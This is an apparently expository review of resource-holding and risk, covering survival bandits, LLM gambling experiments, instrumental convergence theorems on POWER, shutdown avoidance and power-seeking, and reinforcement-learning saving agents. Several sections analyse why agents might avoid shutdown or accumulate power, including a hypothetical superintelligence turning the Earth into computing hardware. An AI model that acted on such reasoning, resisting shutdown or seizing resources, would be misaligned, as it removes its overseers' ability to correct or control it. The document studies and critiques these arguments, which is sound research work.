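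If the agent keeps 5 units, there is a 90% chance that no bill comes and it can spend them one step later. There is a 10% chance that they pay the bill and save the rest of the run. If the rest of the run is worth V units of reward, the reserve is worth

0.99 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × V)

If V is above about 5.5, the reserve is worth more than the 5 units the agent would get by spending it now. If V is 40, the reserve is worth 8.4. The agent should keep exactly 5 units, because four wouldn't cover the bill and a sixth wouldn't make it any safer. This precautionary saving stops being worthwhile near a deadline, when the remaining run is worth too little to protect.

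Uncertainty about the return on savings can have the opposite effect. Tannira and Bettencourt calculate the certain growth rate that would be as good as risky growth for an agent with diminishing returns. If growth averages g per step with volatility σ, that rate is g − ησ²/2, where η again measures how quickly returns diminish. With average growth of 5%, volatility of 20% and η = 2, it is only 1%. This is about equal to the discount rate of an agent with γ = 0.99, so even this patient agent has almost no reason to wait.

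Risk matters more when the agent is close to a minimum it needs. The agent in the earlier example had 100 units and needed 84 of them to keep running for ever. By Tannira and Bettencourt's formula, with a logarithmic reward, it would be 6.25 times as averse to proportional risks as an agent with no minimum. But they also suggest that desperate agents may look for options with a small chance of a large gain, such as lotteries. Either caution or gambling can be right, depending on what happens to an agent that runs out.

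### A model of ruin

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that must stop when its budget reaches zero. It builds on the survival bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs that also change its budget. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) concentrates on very long runs, where it uses the chance of ever running out to approximate the chance of running out before the deadline. Jarne Ornia and colleagues keep the deadline, which proves important.

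If the agent has a budget of b and its action brings a reward of R, which may be negative, its next budget is

b′ = b + max(−b, R)

A loss larger than the budget b only takes the budget to zero, so the agent effectively receives the clipped reward, max(−b, R). An agent with 10 units that takes a loss of 100 records a loss of 10, and the run ends.

The value of a policy with budget b is then the sum of two terms:

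value = expected clipped reward + expected future value if the agent survives

The first term reflects limited liability. Because the agent doesn't bear losses beyond its budget, actions with large possible losses look better than they are. The second is a survival term, which makes dangerous actions look worse because a ruined agent loses all its later rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues have the agent maximise only the sum of its rewards, without adding any taste for risk or fear of ruin. Both effects follow from the rule that ends the run.

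The agent in this model is rewarded for gains in its budget, so it never spends the budget on something it values. The model therefore shows how a budget affects the risks an agent should take, but not how much the agent should consume.

### An assistant with one round left

In the paper's main example, the budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction with an AI assistant. If it falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

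| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected clipped reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant's best choice is the extreme answer. The moderate answer has the highest expected reward when losses are counted in full, 2.5 units above the extreme answer's, but the assistant can lose only the 10 it has left. A loss of 20 is therefore no better than a loss of 100. All that matters is how often each answer goes wrong, and the extreme answer goes wrong half as often.

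An assistant with a larger budget bears more of the possible loss. In the last round, the extreme answer is better if the budget is below 50, and the moderate answer is better if it is above 50.

The assistant has more to lose from running out when many rounds remain. Once it has more than 20 units, it can give a moderate answer that goes wrong and still continue. Starting from 10, it can reach 21 safely by asking for more detail 11 times, or it can give one extreme answer and then ask once, which takes two rounds but has a 5% chance of ending the conversation. The faster route saves nine rounds, which are worth about 63 units at 7 units a round. On this rough calculation, the safe route becomes better when about 180 rounds remain, because 5% of the later rewards is then worth more than 63 units. This fits the paper's plot of the best policy, in which the assistant stops taking the risky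 action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

Those 11 requests for detail are the best policy for the assistant's objective, so this accumulation is not hoarding, although an observer might take the requests as a sign that the assistant wants a large budget for its own sake.

### What the theorems say

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results.

With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward, regardless of the risk of ruin. A budget that can cover the worst possible loss at every remaining step is certainly large enough, because it makes ruin impossible. Increasing the budget further doesn't change the agent's choices.

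Two theorems describe when an agent with a small budget plays safe. According to the first, it chooses the action most likely to keep it running for one more step if that action's advantage in survival probability is at least

(reward given up now + highest future value − lowest future value) / highest future value

Here the highest and lowest future values are the values of the best and worst budgets the agent could have at the next step. The highest value grows with the horizon. The paper argues that the gap between the two usually grows more slowly, because an agent with time to spare can recover from a low budget. A very small improvement in safety would then be enough to change the agent's choice.

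The other safety theorem is about surviving until the deadline. The agent chooses the action most likely to let it survive that long if the action's advantage in survival probability, multiplied by the agent's budget, is at least as large as the return the agent gives up in runs that survive.

By the last theorem, an agent with a small enough budget close to the deadline gambles by choosing the action with the greatest upside, meaning the expected reward with losses left out. In the assistant example, the upsides are 1 for asking, 9 for the moderate answer and 9.5 for the extreme one. At the last step the agent has no future value to protect, so it gambles if the advantage in upside is at least as large as its remaining budget.

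These are sufficient conditions, so an agent may also play safe or gamble when they don't hold. They assume a single resource that comes in discrete amounts, known probabilities and rewards, and an agent that plans perfectly. An agent that had to learn the odds, or could replace lost money with computing time, might need a different reserve.

### Computed policies and language models

The paper's numerical experiments use the same assumptions. They illustrate the theory but don't test whether agents learn to follow it, because Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated the best policies by working backwards from the deadline. Besides the assistant, they examined a random problem with ten actions and rewards between −20 and 20. In both problems, agents with small budgets gained from limited liability over short horizons. Over longer horizons, they gave up some expected reward to stay safe, but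 gave up less as the budget grew.

In their third problem, which isolates gambling, a player can take a certain gain of $1 or flip a coin to win or lose $10. The certain gain is safer and better on average, so the only reason to flip is limited liability, which means a player can't lose more than they have. In the last round, a player with less than $8 should flip, because an even chance of winning $10 is worth $5, which is more than the certain $1 plus half of what the player already has.

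The paper tests five language models on this problem, with a starting budget of $1. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With ten rounds to play, all five took the certain dollar first. With three rounds, the reasoning models flipped the coin and the other two took the dollar. When prompted to answer quickly, the reasoning models also took the dollar.

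The reasoning models' choices match the best policy. In the three-round game, flipping first gives an expected final budget of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar. But the paper presents these results as illustrations without statistical weight, and the models' stated reasons match the theory less well than their choices do. Gemini 2.5 Pro limited the player's losses to the available money in the three-round game but subtracted the full $10 in the last round of the ten-round game, so its correct choice there doesn't show that it weighed limited liability against survival.

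The prompt is also unclear about debt. A player who loses must pay $10, and the game stops when the money runs out, but the rules don't specify whether the player still owes the rest. If the debt counts, taking the dollar is better even with three rounds left. GPT-4o subtracted the full $10, while o3 assumed that the player could lose only the dollar. Their choices may therefore differ because they interpreted the rules differently, as well as because they did different amounts of reasoning.

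Poker provides some evidence of caution. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six newer models play Texas Hold'em. When one player got fewer chips and the others' chips were unchanged, most models played more cautiously. The researchers also raised the larger compulsory bet from 10 chips to 200 while every player still started with 1,000. Five of the six models then entered fewer hands, and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. The baseline sessions lasted 100 hands, so most decisions came well before the end, and the theory also predicts caution that far from the end. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that agents in a simulated world hesitated to cross a deadly area to complete their task.

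Limited liability does not explain all gambling by language models. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 to play a slot machine on which they would lose an average of 10% of each bet. A model that knew the odds should have stopped immediately. When every bet was $10, each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When the models could choose bets between $5 and $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%. After a loss, the fraction of their remaining money that they bet rose by an average of 58%.

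The models paid for these losses out of their own balance, so they had no debt to escape. In a further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the main cause of bankruptcy was the freedom to change the bet after a loss. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose one bet and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. A test for rational gambling near ruin therefore needs a comparison in which the agent bears its losses in full. If it gambles just as much there, limited liability doesn't explain the gambling.

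### Why the user may want a different reserve

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also consider a user who remains responsible for losses after the agent has stopped. For example, a trading agent might stop at bankruptcy while its owner still has to repay the debts. In the last round of the assistant example, this user would value the three actions at 1, 7 and 4.5, and so would want the moderate answer, while the assistant's best choice is the extreme one. The user might also want the assistant to enter that round with more than 50 units, because both would then prefer the same action.

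Increasing the penalty for a disaster from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't help, because an assistant with 10 units would still lose only 10. The designer could instead reward a safe alternative. Asking for more detail always produces a neutral outcome, which neither answer can produce, so a bonus of more than 8 for that outcome would make asking the best choice in the last round. The paper proves that a designer can always rule out a bad outcome in this way if some action shares no possible outcomes with the actions that risk it. Without such an action, the method isn't guaranteed to work. For instance, the moderate answer shares its good outcome with the extreme answer, so rewarding that outcome would encourage both.

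An agent that plans only a few rounds ahead may gamble with a reserve that the user would like to keep for later. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the extra planning time needed to make a safer action best is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by that action's advantage in survival probability. If the action is only slightly safer, the agent may have to plan much further ahead.

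Another option is to include the user's concern about ruin in the objective. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) does this by adding an adjustable weight on avoiding ruin to expected reward. But users don't always want more caution. In the example of the 5-unit bill, the agent kept a reserve because it would lose the rest of the run if it were shut down. A user who could restart it immediately at no cost would lose almost nothing, and would do better if the agent spent those 5 units on the task. The agent is therefore keeping more than the user's objective calls for, even though the reserve isn't hoarding by the agent's own objective.

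## What do the theorems on instrumental convergence say about gathering resources?

The calculations so far showed how much an agent should hold given a known objective. Theorems on instrumental convergence are meant for cases where the objective is unknown. They identify actions that would be best under most of the objectives an agent might have. If gathering resources is such an action, someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal can still predict that the agent will gather them.

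An agent has to choose between keeping a resource and spending it only if a unit used now is gone later and the agent cares when it uses that unit. Each of the main theorems leaves out at least one of these conditions, so these theorems can show that resources are useful, but not how long an agent will keep gathering them before using them.

### Gathering at no cost

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into separate regions. At every step, the agent allocates resources to the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. Resources that the agent doesn't allocate stay in its pool unchanged, so it loses nothing by holding them. The agent's utility, a number that measures how well an outcome meets its goals, is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the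 states of the regions.

The model is meant to determine whether an agent would leave a region alone if it didn't care what happened there. A null action is an action that produces no new resources. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region in which every step returns all the resources the agent puts in and at least one step produces more. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no resources to start.

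If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then by the first theorem at least one best plan gathers resources from the region, though others may not. By the second theorem, every best plan takes at least one gathering action in the region if the extra resources make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them. The third theorem extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

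Under these assumptions, gathering resources never competes with using them. The cheap lunch may draw only on resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle, and it returns them. Delay doesn't reduce utility either, because utility depends only on the final state of the universe.

The formal definition of a cheap lunch excludes some ordinary investments, because it requires each action to return what the agent put in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since panels eventually repay the energy used to make them. But building a panel uses energy long before the panel produces any, so it doesn't meet the definition. A crop that took several steps to ripen would fail for the same reason.

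The paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how the model treats a surplus. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region of 100 bits, and the regions it cares about contain at least 100 zeros. Every best plan then burns at least 99 of the 100 bits, because the agent can use the energy to flip those zeros.

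But if there are only ten zeros elsewhere, the agent needs ten units of energy. It would do equally well by burning the other 90 bits and never using the energy or by leaving them alone. The model gives no basis for calling the 90 unused units hoarding, because gathering and holding them carries no penalty. An agent that received a discounted reward at every step for each 1 would instead flip a bit as soon as it had the energy, because each step of delay would lose some reward.

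### How POWER measures an agent's position

Turner and colleagues use the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which rewards arrive at every step and γ can take any value. They define the POWER of a state as a measure of how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the value of state s to an agent that follows the best policy for its reward function. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step, so that the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

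If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, an agent stuck in one state forever can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, and one that can settle in the best of n states can expect n/(n + 1). POWER is therefore higher when the agent has more states to choose from. The first three rows of the table come from an example by Turner and colleagues, and the last two apply their definition to options that the agent can reach only after a delay.

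| What the agent can do from its present state | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remain in one state for ever | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Settle in either of two states | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Choose between two states, but visit one of them only every other step | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Settle in any of three states after a one-step delay | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
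| Settle in any of three states after a ten-step delay | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

A higher γ can raise POWER, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the third row it lowers POWER, because a patient agent gives weight to the steps when its favourite state is unavailable.

### The price of a delay

The second and fourth rows resemble a choice between using what one has and gathering more first. Two options now have a POWER of 2/3. If the agent must first spend a step in a waiting state, where it can expect a reward of 1/2, three options have a POWER of

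(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4

This exceeds 2/3 only if γ is greater than 2/3, so a less patient agent has more POWER with the two options it can use immediately.

Longer delays reduce POWER further. For a delay of d steps, γᵈ replaces γ in the formula, so three options give more POWER than two only if γᵈ is greater than 2/3. This limits the delay to three steps for an agent with γ = 0.9 and 40 steps for an agent with γ = 0.99. Even an unlimited number of options, which would guarantee a reward of almost 1, would give more POWER than two only if the delay were at most 10 steps for the first agent and 109 for the second.

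The more options an agent already has, the less it gains from others. With γ = 0.99, an agent with 199 options has a POWER of 0.995, the same as if it waited one step and then had unlimited options. An agent with more than 199 options would therefore lose POWER by waiting even one step. This threshold depends on the assumption about rewards. If a few rare outcomes were vastly better than all the others, more options would remain worth waiting for. But POWER doesn't by itself favour endless gathering, and how many steps of gathering are worthwhile depends on γ, much as it did for a stock with a known use.

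A position can also have more POWER without being the better choice for most goals. At γ = 2/3, the two positions have equal POWER, but waiting for the third option is best for only about 47% of randomly drawn reward functions. That share reaches half when γ is about 0.75.

### What the theorems prove at each discount factor

Turner and colleagues prove two kinds of result. The first kind holds at every value of γ. Suppose the possible futures after one action include a copy of all the possible futures after another, with different states in the same places. The action with more possible futures then tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. "Tends to" means that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the action with more futures as favour the other.

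One set of futures contains a copy of another only if the timing also matches. If the agent gathers for ten steps before using anything, every reward from use comes ten steps later than if it had used its resources at once, so the first branch doesn't contain a copy of the second. The results that hold for every discount factor γ therefore don't cover a choice between gathering first and using resources now.

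The second kind of result allows delays but applies only when γ = 1. The agent then maximises its average reward over an infinite run, so rewards from any finite period make no difference. The average depends on the set of situations in which the agent can remain or to which it can keep returning. Turner and colleagues prove that the best policies tend to lead to larger sets of such situations. These policies therefore tend to avoid a shutdown state, from which the agent can reach nothing else.

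At γ = 1, a delay doesn't lower the average reward, so gathering again carries no penalty. A farmer who leaves corn in the barn for a thousand seasons before living off the harvest has the same long-run average reward as one who starts at once, so both follow a best policy by this standard. A theorem about average reward therefore can't be used to tell a useful thousand-season build-up from a pointless one.

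Choices between keeping and spending resources fall between these two cases, because delays occur and reduce the value of rewards. Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding result about which actions are optimal to future work. In the discussion section of the final version of their paper, they extrapolate from their results to conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but none of their theorems proves this.

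The conjecture may well be true in many environments, but it leaves out the return on saved resources, which also affects how much a patient agent accumulates.

### More POWER, but the wrong choice

The best policies don't always tend to seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of how well the best policies do. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix. At γ = 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three final situations. The other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3. If the agent's favourite situation is one of the two that both states can reach, going through the more powerful state is a detour, so that state is worth visiting only when the favourite is the third situation.

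The same gap appears with a stock. Suppose a storehouse contains ten sacks of corn, and in one step the agent can keep them all or reduce the stock to any lower level. Each level from 0 to 10 is a state with its own random reward. The agent's POWER rises with every sack it holds, from 1/2 with an empty storehouse, where it has no choice, to 11/12 with ten sacks, where it can choose among 11 levels.

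But keeping all ten sacks is the best policy only if the full storehouse has the highest reward of the 11 levels, which is true for one reward function in 11. For the other ten in 11, the agent should give up at least one sack immediately. A full storehouse is the best position for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal, but once the agent knows it, most of the other options are worth nothing to it.

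Random rewards attach to states, so in the example a goal of having exactly seven sacks of corn is as likely as a goal of having ten. The model doesn't include any use for the corn. A model closer to ordinary resource use would need separate states for what the agent does with the corn, and the results would depend on how many of these states the modeller included.

### POWER in mazes

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER for agents moving through grids and mazes. In each environment, Harris drew random sets of rewards for the cells and calculated the best policy for each set. The results therefore describe ideal agents and don't show what trained agents do.

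In a three-by-three grid, an agent in the centre had more POWER than one in a corner, because it had more moves available and was closer to the other cells. In a maze, a short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at every junction, less in the corridors and least at the dead ends. A far-sighted agent had much more POWER at a junction near the centre than at one near the edge. The central junction was at most seven steps from any cell, while the outer one was at least ten steps from the far corner.

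Harris then varied γ from 0.01 to 0.99. As γ rose, high POWER became concentrated in fewer, more central cells. The same pattern appeared in an irregular grid of 220 cells. This might give far-sighted agents a reason to compete for the same few places, although Harris cautions that experiments with one agent can't settle that.

The maps show only relative concentration, because their colours run from the lowest POWER to the highest at each value of γ. The absolute differences between cells become small for patient agents, because a patient agent in the wrong part of a maze can walk back with little loss. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can therefore differ by at most 0.01, and the two junctions by at most 0.07.

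An agent can't recover corn it has eaten as easily as it can return to a position in a maze. In the storehouse example, emptying the store reduces POWER from 11/12 to 1/2, no matter how patient the agent is. The gridworld results show how patience changes the value of a good position, but not how much of a consumable resource an agent should hold, because a maze has no stock to use up.

In reply to a reader's question, Harris describes how an agent might both accumulate POWER and spend it. A superintelligent agent that wanted to make paperclips could first accumulate POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into computing hardware. This stage would look much the same for an agent that wanted thumbtacks or pencils. The agent would then spend its POWER on its particular goal, giving up other options until it had none left. Harris expects the agents' behaviour to differ only in this second stage.

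Most formal work on instrumental convergence leaves out this second stage. Harris presents the story as hypothetical and suggests testing it by recording POWER at each state an agent visits and checking whether it rises and then falls. With random rewards between 0 and 1, POWER can't fall below 1/2, so "zero POWER" must mean the lowest possible level. A fall in POWER also wouldn't prove that the agent had used any resources. Harris agrees with the reader that a person's options shrink over a finite life. An agent's POWER similarly falls as a deadline approaches, even if the agent spends nothing.

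### Goals left open by training

All these results average over goals, but training favours some goals over others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent learns a goal during training, represented by a reward function that may differ from the one the designers used. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal.

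The set can include goals that the designers didn't intend. In CoinRun, a video game used in research, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its training was equally compatible with the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to pick any goal in this set. They then put the agent in a new state, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training never tested the rewards of the states ahead, so those rewards can take any values. One action leads to shutdown. The agent can receive the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can collect another state's reward each time it returns to that state.

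This is where weak discounting matters. For each state the agent can revisit, the proof adds up the visits, multiplying each by γ for every step of delay. The total must exceed 1. If the agent first reaches a state after d steps and can then stay there, the condition is

γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ) > 1

If n reachable states satisfy the condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Suppose there is one such state at each distance along a very long corridor. With γ = 0.5, only the nearest state satisfies the condition, so at least half of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With γ = 0.9, 22 states satisfy it and the share is at least about 96%. With γ = 0.99, 459 states satisfy it and the share is above 99.7%.

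The theorem is about shutdown and doesn't model a stock of resources. If running out ended the run, the theorem would imply that most agents have a reason not to spend their last unit, but it wouldn't show how many more units they should hold.

The random choice of goal is also a strong assumption. If CoinRun agents had random preferences about every unfamiliar state, they would have behaved erratically when the coin moved. Instead they ran to the end of the level, as they had in training. Learned goals seem to carry over to new situations in simpler and more regular ways than randomly drawn goals would. A simple goal might still favour avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, but counting the compatible goals wouldn't show how likely that is.

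### From what helps a goal to what an agent pursues

Even a theorem that covered stocks and delays wouldn't establish that agents are likely to pursue resources just because resources are useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad argues that the first claim doesn't establish the second.

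Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of a person's goals. Most people still wouldn't rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. In a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad restates the point in terms of sets of goals. Something that helps with one goal may interfere with others, so predicting what an agent will do requires assumptions about all its goals and how much it values each. For example, a delivery company's agent might fill more orders next month if it built up a large inventory this month, but it may ship the goods now if it also cares about today's customers.

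Arguments that AI could bring about a catastrophe also depend on a third claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would pursue power so far that they would permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue a salary, few rob banks and almost nobody seeks to rule the world, although money and power are useful at every scale. Likewise, an agent can have a reason to hold some of a resource, such as corn, without having a reason to hold as much as it can.

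Thorstad raises three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues. The first is that their theorems support claims about avoiding shutdown, but they move from there to claims about accumulating resources "without extended argument". An agent might need resources to keep its options open, but Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who questions whether it would also need to disempower people. Disempowering people could also remove options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

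The second objection is that the results depend on how a modeller counts states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Someone could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike, but if similar states shouldn't count separately, counting states isn't a good way to predict what the agent would do.

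The objection applies to the storehouse. With 11 levels of stock, emptying the store is optimal for only one random reward function in 11. But suppose the modeller distinguishes 1,000 versions of an empty store, according to what the agent did with the corn. Only ten states then have corn left, and emptying the store is optimal for 99% of random reward functions. This finer description is defensible, because there are usually more ways to use a resource than to hold it. Counting goals can therefore predict either holding or spending, depending on how finely the modeller divides the states.

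The third objection is that we can learn little about an agent's actual goals by rearranging them. Thorstad considers someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values this person places on the two acts would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Likewise, the number of alternative goals that favour gathering resources doesn't show how likely training is to produce them. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives.

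### The case for a weaker claim

The most developed reply comes from Tarsney, who accepts that earlier theorems depend on narrow assumptions but thinks they capture something true. Tarsney uses randomly generated goals to represent an observer's ignorance about what an agent wants, so they needn't describe how training works. If most possible goals favour seeking power, developers who can't be sure what goal training has produced can't be very confident before release that the agent won't seek power. This answers part of the third objection, because it treats the count of goals that favour seeking power as a starting point that evidence about training can change.

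Tarsney's framework also handles the objection about multiple goals, because it gives an agent a single utility function over final outcomes that includes everything the agent cares about and how much. An agent that values both profit and honesty ranks a dishonest fortune below an honest living. The agent faces a decision tree, with branches for its choices and for chance events, and chooses the branch with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, the framework assumes that every utility function is possible and that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged.

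In this framework, an agent never has a reason to refuse extra resources if it can always discard them without penalty. An agent with ten sacks can discard five and bring about every outcome open to an agent with five, so no utility function makes the smaller stock better.

Eating a sack of food this season differs from discarding it because eating it lets an agent reach outcomes that it can't reach by keeping the sack. Keeping it also leads to outcomes that eating it rules out, so neither set of outcomes contains the other. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options, so in many situations one can't predict its choice without knowing more about what it wants. Tarsney argues that the prediction is better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since they could go on to achieve almost anything. But even these agents couldn't go back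 and use a saved resource earlier.

In the original corn example, predicting the best choice depends heavily on knowing the agent's goal. The agent can eat its ten sacks now or plant everything for four seasons and then eat any number of sacks from 0 to 160. Eating now leads to one outcome and planting to 161. If all assignments of utility are equally likely, planting is best in 161 cases out of 162, or more than 99%. But this assumption gives a wish to eat exactly 37 sacks in the fifth season the same weight as a wish to eat as much as possible. An agent that wants to eat as much as possible should still eat the ten sacks today if its γ is 0.4.

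## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn to save the right amount?

The theorems on instrumental convergence mostly describe agents that already follow the best policy for their goals. A trained agent has to find its policy by trial and error, so it may save too much or too little even when its objective is clear. To measure the error, researchers need a task whose best saving policy they can calculate. Economists have many such tasks, and some economists now train reinforcement-learning agents on them.

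*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes two reasons economists train reinforcement-learning agents. Some want the agent's final policy as a solution to their model. Others study the mistakes it makes while learning, because people may make similar ones. Both kinds of work suggest that agents can come close to the best policy, but that the same algorithm can also produce some agents that overspend and others that hoard.

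### An agent that starts from nothing

In *Learning from zero*, Shi (2022) trained agents in a small model economy. At each step the agent consumes part of its output and invests the rest as capital. The k units of capital are used up in producing z × k^0.4 units of output at the next step, where z is a random level of productivity. The reward is the logarithm of consumption, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The best policy is to invest a constant 39.6% of output (0.4 × γ).

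The agent doesn't know how capital produces output, or even how consumption produces reward. It learns with an actor-critic method, which uses two neural networks. The actor takes the current output and chooses the share to consume. The critic estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from consuming a given share. Learning proceeds in four steps:

1. The actor chooses a share, and the algorithm adds random noise so that the agent also tries other shares.
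2. The agent receives its reward and its next output, and stores the experience in a memory.
3. The algorithm draws a random batch of past experiences and compares the critic's estimate for each with a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next step. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference.
4. It adjusts the actor towards shares that the critic rates more highly.

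Investing brings no immediate reward, so the actor learns the value of investing only through the critic. If the critic wrongly estimates the value of next season's output, the agent will save the wrong amount, even if it observes its rewards accurately.

Shi compared three agents that differed only in how much exploratory noise the algorithm added. After the same amount of training, the agent with the middle level had a policy very close to the optimal one and consumed almost as much as an agent that knew the whole model. It also learned faster than both the agent with less noise and the agent with more, although Rawat's survey reports that more exploration speeds up learning.

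In one experiment, Shi permanently changed the economy so that periods of high and low productivity lasted longer. Of the other two agents, the low-exploration one then consumed nearly all its output, and the high-exploration one invested nearly all of it. The best share to invest was still 39.6%, so the high-exploration agent was hoarding in the strict sense. It had no preference for capital itself and had the same objective as the other agents.

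Shi calls this agent "overly adventurous", which describes its behaviour more than it explains it. With only one agent at each exploration level, chance may account for some of the difference. Shi also warns that a level that is high for one task may be low for another, so these results don't show that exploration generally leads to hoarding.

### Large errors in the stock can cost very little

We can calculate how much an agent loses in Shi's economy by always investing the wrong share. If it invests a share s of its output at every step, its average discounted reward is a constant plus

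ln(1 − s) + 0.656 × ln s

The first term is the share left to consume, and the second is the effect of investment on later output. The number 0.656 is 0.396/(1 − 0.396). The table converts the lost reward into an equal percentage cut in consumption at every step.

| Share of output invested | Long-run capital, compared with the best policy | Loss, as a cut in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 60% |
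| 30% | 63% | 3.4% |
| 39.6% | 100% | None |
| 50% | 147% | 3.5% |
| 95% | 430% | 85% |

An agent that invests half its output holds 47% more capital than it should, but its loss is equivalent to only 3.5% of consumption. Training corrects a policy through differences in reward, so once the agent is roughly right, the reward signal for correcting it is weak. Someone who judged the agent only by its reward would also find it nearly perfect and miss the excess capital.

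Rawat ran a similar test with a household whose capital loses 10% of its value at each step and whose γ is 0.96. The test compared two reinforcement-learning methods, with ten training runs each, against a precise numerical solution. The methods were proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far the policy can change in one update, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the actor-critic method that Shi adapted.

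The typical error in consumption was about 0.09 units for PPO and 0.19 for DDPG, in an economy where long-run consumption is about 1.26. Yet over 200 steps, PPO's total reward was only 0.04 below the numerical solution's 45.86, and DDPG's was 0.69 below. DDPG's shortfall is equivalent to consuming about 0.35% less at each step, and is smaller than the statistical uncertainty across the training runs.

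Atashbar and Shi (2023), in *AI and Macroeconomic Modeling*, let a DDPG agent choose how much to work as well as how much to consume. Its choices came close to optimal, but only after a very large number of simulated periods, partly because the agent had to generate all its own experience. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) reports that a saving policy trained by gradient descent closely matched the optimal one, although the training maximised reward from only one starting level of wealth.

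### Households that learn from unemployment

Shi's agents invest because capital is productive. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026) studies simulated households without that reason to save. Their savings earn about 1% a quarter and γ is about 0.97, so γ × A is about 0.98. This is below 1, so a household facing no risk would spend down its savings.

Each quarter, an employed household has a 6% chance of losing its job, which cuts its income to 47% of its wage. An unemployed household has a 61% chance of still being unemployed the next quarter. Households can't borrow to cover the lost income, so the best policy includes some precautionary saving.

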